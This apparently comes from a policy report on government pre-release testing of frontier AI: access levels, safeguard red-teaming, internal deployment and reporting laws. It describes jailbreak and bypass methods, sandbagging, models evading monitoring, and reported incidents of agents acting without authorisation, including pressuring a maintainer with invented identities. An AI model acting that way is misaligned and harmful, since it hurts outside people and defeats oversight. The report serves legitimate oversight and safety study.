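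*Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) dates Google DeepMind's testing with the institute to November 2023, saying that the company has worked with it since its inception "to test our most capable models". The testing therefore began about two years before the written agreement. The published memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI still do not describe such testing, and either company could stop providing models without breaching its memorandum.

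### From handover to publication

The institute set out its procedure in October 2024, when it called the scheme a pilot and an "ideal end state". Before a model arrives, staff map the routes by which a capability could lead to harm, such as the steps between writing code and attacking a power grid, and design tests around them. They also run their standard tests on publicly available models from time to time, to get scores they can compare with a new model's.

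None of the three memoranda specifies how early the company must hand over the model. The timing matters because a worrying result in the light round of tests triggers the standard round, which can trigger the intensive one. Testing a model that needed all three could easily take over a month. If the company delivers the model two weeks before launch, the institute can finish the light round and perhaps start the standard one.

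The 2024 procedure covers four areas:

- misuse, especially help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks
- effects on society, including whether a model can manipulate people's beliefs
- autonomy, meaning whether a model can carry out long tasks in ways that limit human oversight
- safeguards, meaning how well the developer's protections stand up to attack

In the light round, software gives the model large sets of questions and tasks, and another AI model marks the answers against guidance written by specialists. The AI Security Institute checks these marks against scores from human experts. In cyber tests, the model often has to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", which makes success easy to score. The institute warns against drawing strong conclusions from automated results alone, because the tests do not closely resemble real use.

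In the later rounds, human specialists question the model about the known steps of a particular crime, for example, or give it a broad goal and see how far it gets. In the most expensive kind of study, one group of volunteers attempts a task with the model's help and another uses ordinary tools such as internet search. The difference between the groups' results measures how much the model adds. At each stage, the testers also try to bring out abilities that a casual user would miss, by rewriting prompts, training the model further or connecting it to software tools. They keep the tasks they practise on separate from the tasks they score.

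In principle, the developer receives feedback in time to act on it, since one purpose of the testing is to let it strengthen safeguards before launch. Other governments may also see results early. Anthropic said the institute had shared its findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its American counterpart under the agreement between the two. The memoranda do not specify whether the company must see the findings first or may comment on a draft.

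The public sees only part of the institute's test results. The trade association techUK (2024) explained that the institute would limit the publication of proprietary, sensitive and national security information, and would keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. A developer that wanted something left out would most naturally call it proprietary, and the published terms do not say who decides such a request. In 2024, the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will UK’s unique AI regulatory model survive its election* listed the lack of transparency about results among the concerns of MPs on the science committee.

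### A published result

The institute's published work on hacking shows some of what the tests find. In spring 2026 it ran seven language models through two "cyber ranges", purpose-built computer networks in which a model must carry out a long sequence of attack steps. Such a sequence is harder than finding a single flag, because the model must work out what to do next after each success or failure. A few weeks later the institute reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it called one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the multi-step attack simulations.

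In a comparison from the summer, the institute found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. This gap is roughly how long a government has between learning that a closed model can do something dangerous and seeing the same ability in a model anyone can download.

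Both results depend on how the institute ran the tests. In 2026 it found that raising the limit on an AI agent's computing power changes the agent's measured capability and how fast the frontier appears to move. A low limit makes a model look weaker than it is. The institute also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and undetected cheating makes a model look stronger than it is. A single score is therefore less informative than a comparison made under the same conditions.

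### Why companies take part anyway

The institute is good at finding weaknesses that the companies need to know about. In February 2026 it published an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, and a developer would much rather learn of such a weakness from a friendly tester than from a criminal. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were deployed and with drawing top technical staff into government at less than private-sector pay. The minister for AI said in a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), that the institute now has more than a hundred technical experts.

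A government tester can also have information that a company cannot. Judging whether a model would help someone build a weapon requires knowing in detail how attacks work and who might attempt them, and much of that is secret. Private evaluators can match the institute's engineering, but few have access to a state's intelligence about threats.

Pre-release testing also rests on companies' concern for their reputation. A company has an obvious interest in declaring its own model safe, which a government institute does not share. Isaac and Larter present outside testing as an important part of Google DeepMind's own safety strategy. Refusing to be tested can embarrass a company, which is why MPs proposed publishing the names of companies that withheld models.

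Companies probably hope for lighter regulation as well. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes how ministers were drafting a bill on the public-safety risks of frontier AI, and a voluntary system that works is the best argument against a compulsory one. The memoranda that mention the institute also discuss government use of the companies' products. The Google DeepMind text rules out any advantage in procurement, but companies still benefit from a good relationship with a large potential customer.

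These incentives can weaken. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute faces growing competition from other public bodies and American non-profits, and a developer that can get similar tests in its own country has less need of the institute. The institute also disclosed in 2026 that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It published an account of the incident and tightened its security, but a developer would still have to consider the incident when deciding where to send its next model.

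### The powers it lacks

The institute cannot demand access to a model or delay its release. Like the American testers under Executive Order 14409, it can warn a company that a model is dangerous but cannot block the release.

This caused little open conflict until September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. The institute regained access only after 17 days. The companies had no dispute with Britain, but Britain had no legal claim it could use to contest the request.

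In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or "action when public and company safety assessments differ". The committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of a statutory power to obtain models and the lack of a power to restrict or halt their use. Another gap concerns controls on models that companies are still training or using only internally.

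### The argument over a statute

Before taking office, Labour promised to close at least some of these gaps. Its 2024 manifesto proposed binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said legislation would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties, but two years later there was no such law.

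Pressure for legislation grew in the autumn of 2026, though its supporters wanted different things. On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee's main concerns were discrimination, privacy and redress for people whom AI systems harm, with examples such as sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners. It wanted the law to cover the companies that build AI systems as well as those that use them. A bill could meet all these concerns and still give the institute no right to see a model before release. The business committee's report two months later dealt directly with pre-release access.

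The government has been reluctant to legislate. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the necessary data centres and its copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told the website Tech Policy Press that this overstated the law. Training on unlicensed material exposes a developer to a civil claim from the owners, which is different from a ban. Even if Narayan were right about training in Britain, the institute would still need access to models trained in America.

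In his speech of 12 October, Narayan was more open to legislation "wherever necessary", but he stressed expertise over law. He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when Parliament created an inspectorate with four inspectors. His point about capability is fair, but the factory inspectors also had a legal right to enter the mills. The AI Security Institute has far more staff but no equivalent right.

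A better argument for caution is that a British statute might have limited reach. Most leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction, as the business committee acknowledges. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then launch there late, and the condition would not cover a model used only inside the developer's American offices. If the US government again told a company to withhold a model, the company would have to disobey one government or the other, and Britain is the smaller market.

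That weakens the case for a statute but doesn't defeat it. Companies with British staff, offices and customers would find a legal duty harder to set aside than a memorandum. A duty would also give them a reason to refuse if another government asked them to stop cooperating. And it would cover developers that see no benefit in being tested, which a voluntary system is least able to deal with.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has chosen to seek an international agreement first. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question prime ministers, that humans must remain in control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles for a "Manchester Compact" that Britain will seek during its G20 presidency in 2027: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves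 the public good. Burnham suggested that the independent experts could be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). That would go well beyond testing a finished model. For now he has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help. In its announcement, his office promises to pass a bill on cyber security for essential services but does not mention one on frontier AI.

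The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there could reach developers that an Act of Parliament could not. But it would need the consent of the government that had just asked companies to keep their models from British testers. Time is also a difficulty. The institute said in a letter, which Burnham read to the committee, that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models, that there was evidence this was speeding up development, and that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee them. Parliament could draft a power to obtain models while the G20 talks went on. The business committee has asked for domestic measures in the short and medium term alongside an international convention.

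## How much of a model can government testers reach?

Access to a model can mean typing questions into a nearly finished product, or retraining the model and examining the numbers inside it. The published British and American texts that promise access do not specify which kind. Public evidence suggests that government testers have gone well beyond ordinary use, mainly by getting versions with weaker safeguards. No published account shows them examining the internal workings of a closed commercial model or holding its weights.

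The question of what access outsiders need goes back to work on "structured access", in which a developer keeps the model on its own machines and outsiders use it through a controlled interface. In 2023 Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager divided this access into types, including sampling a model's output, inspecting the model, fine-tuning it and modifying it. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) note in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that the pair found it largely unclear which functions would help researchers most.

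*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) took its terms from software testing. With black-box access, a tester sees only a system's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access gives full access to the system. The paper argued that most outside audits had used black-box access and that this left too much hidden.

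### Ordinary queries

At the lowest level of access, testers get nothing before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that this happened to Britain's AI Security Institute with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Testers can still find problems after a launch, but too late for the developer to fix them beforehand.

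The next level of access is ordinary queries, which is roughly what the American and British institutes had in their joint tests of late 2024. Their first report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes tests of a pre-release version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an agent. The institutes' software sent the model a task and a list of tools, and the model proposed an action. The software carried out the action in a sealed virtual environment, returned the result and repeated the cycle until the model succeeded or ran out of time.

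Even this level of access can reveal abilities that a tester limited to asking questions in a chat window would miss. Without tools, the model did much worse than human experts in most parts of a multiple-choice biology test, but with tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

Answering ordinary queries uses some of the developer's computing power and staff time, and it shows outsiders an unreleased product. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, partly because the outputs show how the system would actually behave and partly because deeper access carries more risk. Google made a stronger claim in 2021, telling the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim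 unsubstantiated.

Which side is right depends on what officials want to know. Querying the finished product is the best way to learn what customers will experience, but a poor way to learn what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Testers can try only a tiny share of all possible inputs, so Casper and colleagues consider black-box methods unreliable for finding jailbreaks or backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). Testers also cannot tell whether the model or a filter around it blocked an answer.

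### More attempts and less monitoring

Developers usually limit how many queries a customer can send. Lifting the limit lets testers repeat each task, which can change the measured success rate considerably. In the second joint report, on OpenAI's o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave the model ten attempts at each of 40 hacking challenges. It succeeded in 35% of all attempts but solved 45% of the challenges at least once. The higher figure is often more relevant, because an attacker who can see whether an attack worked can try again. But two equally able models would look different if one were scored on ten attempts and the other on a single attempt.

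Testers may also want the developer not to log their queries, which can reveal what officials know about weapons or worry about most. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer that has seen the questions could train the model to give acceptable answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. However, a developer that stops logging loses a way of noticing if a tester misuses the model.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said in its 2025 account of government testing whether it logged the testers' queries. OpenAI turned off the system that bans accounts for suspicious behaviour, which would otherwise have locked out British testers because of their tests.

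### Why refusals hide ability

Suppose testers give a model 100 hacking tasks. It can solve 60 but refuses 50 of those, so it scores 10. A second model that can solve only 25 and refuses none would score 25 and look more dangerous, although the first could do far more for anyone who got past its refusals.

Counting the refusals is of limited help, because models also refuse tasks they could not have done. If the first model refuses 30 of the 40 tasks it cannot do, the testers see 10 successes, 10 failures and 80 refusals. From these results, they can tell only that the model can do between 10 and 90 of the 100 tasks.

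Testers can narrow that range with a reduced-safeguard model. The developer may provide a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, or turn off the model's filters. In the example, a helpful-only version would solve all 60 tasks. That result matters because refusals can disappear after release, through a jailbreak, further training or theft of the weights.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes tests of two products released in September, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced full working exploits in 245 of 250 trials on flaws in an old version of the Firefox browser. Contracted testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1, the protected version, and did not get a complete working exploit from that model alone.

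The tasks were different, so the two results do not measure exactly how much the safeguards block. But someone who saw only the second result would badly underestimate the model. In four sessions, Trajectory Labs did get a working exploit by splitting the task into harmless-looking requests and using a weaker model to finish it.

Government testers often receive such versions, as CAISI noted when it announced its May 2026 agreements. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes a range of models, from completely unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack against an unprotected version and then refine it against stronger defences.

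### What can go wrong with safeguards off

A model with reduced safeguards will help a malicious tester as readily as an honest one, and even honest testers can lose control of it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a July hacking exercise in which the institute had turned off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents internet access. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

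In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. Staff ended the runs within about an hour of a security alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

The missing filters were only part of the cause. The institute had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by permitted means. In its account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it would review how it assesses testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Government testers may therefore find these versions harder to get or subject to more conditions.

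A high score on a reduced-safeguard version also does not predict harm, because the public cannot use that version. The score may also understate what the model can do. The early o1 that the two institutes tested lacked some of its final safeguards, but it had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. It solved 79% of the easiest hacking tasks that the British team reported, against 90% for the best older model. The testers adapted their software to these faults and warned that a version better suited to tools might do better.

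### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary of those steps. The full text can show a tester whether a model tried a task and failed or decided not to try. It can also reveal dangerous plans that never appear in the final answer.

British testers got related access in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they could read the reasoning of the company's safety monitors, separate models that watch for biological misuse. They also saw internal guidance on what counted as misuse. When a monitor caught an attack, the testers could see why and adjust the attack.

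Seeing the monitor's reasoning saves testers time but makes the safeguards look easier to beat than they are, since criminals cannot see it. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without the extra access. A leak would show attackers how the developer's defences work. Rivals could also use the reasoning text to train their own models.

A model's written reasoning is not always a reliable record of what led to its answer. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at finishing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Innocent-looking reasoning is less reassuring when the model is skilled at controlling what appears there.

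### Retraining the model

With fine-tuning access, testers can train the model on their own examples and see whether it performs better. A small amount of training can remove refusals or bring out knowledge that prompting had not revealed. Fine-tuning is the most direct way to estimate what a customer with fine-tuning rights, or a thief with the weights, could do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, expect fine-tuning to give a more reliable upper limit on a model's abilities than prompting alone.

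A developer that lets government testers train its model risks them creating a harmful version and a recipe for making another. Training can also make the test results misleading, because it can teach a skill as well as reveal one. If the testers' examples contain the method for solving a task, success may show only that the model learned the method from those examples.

The British institute listed further training among its methods in 2024, and Charnock and colleagues report that by 2023 OpenAI had let outsiders fine-tune a model on their own data. Neither company mentions such training in its 2025 account of government testing.

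### Looking inside

Testers can learn more from the same queries if the developer shows them the probability of each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it, although a product with millions of users would produce it often. With the probabilities, the tester can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. Sharing the probabilities is a risk for the developer because outsiders can use them to work out details of the model's design, such as its size.

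Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers can train a "probe", a small program that looks for patterns in these numbers, such as one that tends to appear when the model is lying. They can also use gradients, which show how a slight change to the input or the model would affect the output. Gradients let them search for attacks systematically, while black-box testers mostly have to guess.

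In models with public weights, white-box methods have uncovered harmful behaviour that testing with queries missed. But Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model. The developers of closed models do this work themselves. Anthropic's system card, for example, includes the company's analysis of Mythos 5.1's internals.

Developers have reason to be careful about sharing activations and gradients, since someone with enough of them might reconstruct parts of a model or even its weights. Probes can also give false alarms. For example, a probe trained to detect lying from examples of dishonest answers might flag a story the model writes about a liar.

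### Has any government held the weights?

Nothing in the public record indicates that any government has held the weights of a closed commercial frontier model for testing, though a secret transfer is possible. OpenAI and Anthropic both listed what they gave government testers in 2025, and neither list includes weights. CAISI's May 2026 announcement does not mention weights either. It allows for classified testing, which could involve a copy of the model on government computers or a secure connection to the developer's computers. Governments can download open-weight models like anyone else.

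Holding a copy of the weights would teach testers little more than they could learn through what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. Under this arrangement, testers can run any analysis they like on the developer's machines but cannot copy the model. The paper's comparison of testing methods lists no other restriction.

A government with its own copy of a model could repeat a test years later on exactly the same version, without telling the developer, and the developer could not cut off its access. But the developer would face a greater risk of the model leaking. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and its weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Testing the weights alone can also give a misleading picture of the product, because customers use the model together with the developer's filters, instructions and software tools.

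### What the testers found

The published findings mostly concern safeguards and product security, where companies can fix a flaw and then discuss it publicly. In July 2025, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and found two new vulnerabilities. They could have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless. It then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

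The British institute's work with OpenAI lasted longer. From May to August 2025, it tested protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and the teams met about once a week. When the testers found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the system and the testing started again. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change the product, retrain its filters or correct how it enforced its rules. VentureBeat reported that outside testers found seven universal exploits in ChatGPT Agent.

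Anthropic described five kinds of finding but did not give the total number of findings or the repair times. Some early filters let harmful requests through if the text falsely claimed that a person had already reviewed them, and the company patched that flaw. Another attack exposed a weakness in the design, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack. OpenAI's one-day repair is a poor guide to how long fixes take, because a software bug may need a few hours while a flawed design can need months. Neither company has published enough dates to work out an average.

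Both accounts come from the companies, which chose what to include. UK AISI confirmed in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that it had received non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but it did not publish its own list of flaws or say which remained unfixed. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the company's full set of protections had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated methods and set off so many alerts that the company would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

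### Levels, labels and time

Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels of access for outside evaluators:

- Level 1 includes queries, helpful-only versions, reasoning text and the ability to turn filters off. It might suit a minor update.
- Level 2 adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the filters' responses, for a model that is a big step up from the last.
- Level 3 adds activations, gradients and full internal test reports. It might suit a model whose release depends on the results.

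They think developers could offer the second level now. By this measure, government testers in 2025 had most of the first level and part of the second, because Anthropic let them see its filters' scores.

The labels are not yet standard. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but put unedited reasoning text in the second. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count most of it as grey-box. If an agreement promised only "grey-box access", the two sides could disagree about what that included, so it would be safer to list the functions covered.

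Time limits how much testers can do with the access they get. The European Union's code of practice treats 20 working days as the minimum for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The American framework in Executive Order 14409 offers at most 30 calendar days, or about 21 working days, which is close to the European minimum. Deeper access can make up for some lost time. For example, access to word probabilities reduces the number of queries a test needs. But testers with only a few days cannot design new tests or read hundreds of pages of documentation.

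### Models that recognise a test

All these methods become less reliable if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. In the earlier example, the model openly refused 50 tasks it could do. If it had deliberately given wrong answers to them instead, it would still have scored 10, but testers would have seen no refusals to suggest that the score was too low. Researchers call this sandbagging. Testing a helpful-only version would not necessarily fix it, because removing a model's refusals does not ensure that it performs as well as it can.

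A model may also hide bad behaviour, rather than ability, by behaving well only when watched. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had low rates of deception in Apollo's tests.

The British incident shows how hard it is to establish what a model believed. This matters because an agent that knew it was deceiving a person is a different problem from one that thought it was playing a game. The institute's technical report, as quoted in *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), suggests that agents at one point recognised they were dealing with "real GitHub", the website where programmers share code. But after reviewing the runs, the UK AISI team could not say for certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

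Deeper access should help, though how much is uncertain. A model may state in its reasoning that it suspects a test, but it may leave this out if it can control its reasoning. Fine-tuning on correct answers may bring out an ability the model was withholding. Probes may detect sandbagging from a model's activations even when its text shows no sign of it. But the main evidence for probes comes from open models, and testers need examples of a model holding back to train a probe. They usually have to create those examples themselves, and a model that holds back without being made to may not show the same pattern.

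Testers can also make their tests harder to distinguish from real use. The institute had given its agents internet access partly so that they would work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding finer controls on what agents can reach. These precautions make another incident less likely, but they may also help a model recognise that it is being tested.

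## Can officials see internal deployments and compute logs?

Officials can see very little of either. Government tests usually begin when a developer is getting ready to release a model, so they can miss the use of unreleased models to automate AI research. Officials learn about internal use mainly from confidential summaries that companies send to California, from what companies choose to publish, and from a few outside reviews. No published agreement gives a government live access to a developer's compute logs, which record which jobs ran on which chips, for how long, and for what purpose.

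### Why the strongest models start work inside the company

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 paper from Apollo Research, explains why a developer might release less of what it builds. AI researchers are its scarcest and most valuable workers, so it gains most by using its best model on their tasks. If that succeeds, the company gets a better model sooner, which it can use in the same way, and its lead grows. Selling the model would help rivals catch up. Apollo expected that some systems might only ever be used inside the company that built them.

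This was a forecast, and Apollo acknowledged that outsiders knew little about how companies used their own models. Later evidence supports the first part of the argument better than the second. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) found that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Anthropic then gave it only to a small group of cybersecurity partners, but its stated reason was the harm the model's hacking skills could do, not the help it might give competitors. Companies also seem to keep models internal for less time than when OpenAI held GPT-4 for about six months. Developers still need customers, which pushes them to release their models.

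A shorter period of internal use before release is less reassuring if developers make more progress each week. METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing at twice the historical pace, so six weeks of internal use could bring as much progress as twelve did before. Even after release, staff may run the model with weaker filters, more computing power or access to training systems that no customer gets. Officials who had tested only the commercial version would know little about what the model could do inside the company.

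Companies' own figures suggest that internal use is now routine. Google reported that AI generates half of its new code, and Anthropic's chief executive said the figure at his company was about 90%. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that researchers used its coding agent, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for a new version of Codex. They also report that Anthropic's staff estimated an average fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview. In November 2026 OpenAI published evidence of faster research at the company. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes this evidence as similar to the findings on Anthropic but less alarming.

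None of these figures measures how much closer a company is to its next model. A share of code counts trivial lines along with important ones. A researcher who works four times as fast may still have to wait for chips, which is one possible reason Anthropic's survey figure is higher than METR's estimate of overall progress.

Companies also differ on whether outsiders should test a model before staff start using it widely. In a survey of developers by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, one answer was that outside tests came before broad internal deployment, and another was that they came after. A third was that only the tests for cyber-offence, scheming and situational awareness (whether a model can tell what situation it is in) came first. Outside testing before broad internal use is therefore possible, but not an industry norm.

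In August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during the company's cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI tightened controls on the model's environment and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model improves by trial and error. A government test shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent the incident.

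### What officials would need to see

An official would need the information in the table to judge how far a company has automated its research. The last column lists what companies now disclose, either voluntarily or under the laws described below.

| Information | What it would show | Who discloses it now, and how often |
|---|---|---|
| Models in staff use, and their permissions | Whether AI systems can start training runs or change important code without approval | Some developers, in occasional public documents; signatories of the EU code describe uses, but not necessarily permissions, to the European AI Office |
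| Share of research work done by AI | How much the company still depends on human researchers | Some developers, in irregular surveys and statements; METR, in reviews of Anthropic |
| Experiment throughput | Whether research is growing faster than staff and chips | No regular disclosure |
| Incident records | Whether models evade oversight in real work | Developers, after each incident the law covers: 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York, 2 to 15 days under the EU code |
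| Plans for the next training run | When a stronger model might arrive | No regular disclosure of plans; the EU AI Act requires notice once a developer knows a model will pass 10^25 training operations, but its reach over internal models is unclear |

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 measures of research automation and its effects, and assessed how practical and how commercially sensitive each would be. They consider four of them promising for confidential reports to governments:

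- **AI's part in high-stakes decisions.** When managers approve a training run, for example, they would record whether AI supplied the options, the analysis or a recommendation that people adopted almost unchanged.
- **Subversion incidents.** The company would count attempts by AI systems to sabotage experiments, plant backdoors or manipulate results during real work, and record how staff detected each one.
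- **Distribution of compute.** This divides computing power among training, experiments, internal use of models and service to customers. A shift towards internal use could mean that AI is doing more of the research.
- **Capital share.** This is spending on computing as a percentage of all research and development spending.

The capital share is easy to calculate but hard to interpret. If a company spends $8 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else, its capital share is 80%. If its computing bill rises to $18 billion and its other spending stays the same, the share rises to 90%. The increase might come from many AI agents doing work that people used to do, from more expensive chips, or from one very large training run. Knowing how the company distributed its compute would help an official tell these causes apart.

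None of the 14 measures is a simple count of experiments. Such a count would be useful alongside the others, because a company that triples its experiments without adding staff has probably automated something. But it would be easy to inflate or deflate, since one company might count as a single experiment what another counts as a hundred.

Charnock and colleagues suggest plainer questions: how long models work without human direction (seconds, hours or days), and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They also propose that companies report scores on tests of AI research skill at every major internal update, or every 90 days if that comes sooner.

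Even accurate answers could mislead, because most of these measures record automation that has already happened, and automating the last part of the work may matter most. Suppose AI does 90% of the research work a hundred times as fast as people can, while people do the other 10% at the old speed. The whole process then takes 0.10 + 0.90/100 = 0.109 of the original time, so research goes about nine times as fast. If AI takes over the final 10% at the same speed, research goes a hundred times as fast, but the official would see the automated share rise by only ten percentage points. A shortage of chips would probably keep the speedup well below a hundredfold, but Chan and colleagues also warn that a small change in the measures could accompany a very large change in the pace of research.

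Officials would also depend on figures the company collected about itself. A developer worried about government intervention could understate its automation, perhaps by choosing convenient definitions. Chan and colleagues suggest hiring outside organisations to collect some of the data by a standard method.

### California's confidential summaries

The main American duty to report on internal use comes from California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk for the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million. The summaries are due "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule", according to the office's reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The developer chooses the other schedule and only has to tell the office in writing.

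With three months between reports, a model can be in internal use for weeks before the state receives a summary. If Anthropic reported by calendar quarter, its summary at the end of March 2026 would have reached the state five weeks after staff began using Mythos Preview and one week before the public heard of it. Outsiders can't check whether the summary mentioned the model, because the statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts these reports from California's Public Records Act.

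Legislators changed the bill to take assessments of internal use out of the public disclosure requirements and make the summaries confidential, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. They also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. In those categories, a company may not have to report a dangerous attempt that its staff stopped in time.

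Some confidentiality is reasonable. Delaney and colleagues would put details of a company's defences against malicious employees in a confidential annex, because publishing them could help such an employee. But confidentiality is easier to justify when somebody with access to the evidence checks the summary. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* found that SB 53 has no independent verification mechanism and that the state receives risk summaries without the underlying test data. The law also refers to using a model "extensively" inside the company without defining the word, and doesn't say which changes to a model require an update between reports.

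Developers therefore decide much of what the state learns. They must publish and follow a plan for managing risks from internal use, but Delaney and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum standard for the plan. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May in response to the Californian and European rules, covers externally deployed models. It covers internal models only "in some cases", in connection with the risk that they evade oversight.

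It is also unclear how much of this information reaches the government bodies that test models. The statute lets California pass some reports, such as those from a developer's employees, to the federal government after considering trade secrets and security. From January 2027 the state must publish an anonymised yearly report, but an analysis for the California Legislature describes it as covering critical safety incidents, not internal-use summaries. American and British government testers could therefore know less about a company's internal models than California's emergency planners do.

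New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's provisions on internal use are almost identical to California's, but it also requires developers to register, so officials at least know whom to ask. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and its code of practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of risk that signatories must assess. Delaney and colleagues think the European rules arguably cover internal use, but the AI Act doesn't settle whether they do when a company never puts the model on the market.

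California may soon ask for more. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations from November for transparency into automated AI research and for independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to carry out SB 53, agrees that the state will need to respond to AI that fully automates AI research, but defends the present law as a way to gather evidence for better rules. That defence depends on the quality of the evidence, which nobody outside the companies and the state can yet judge.

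### When companies let reviewers in

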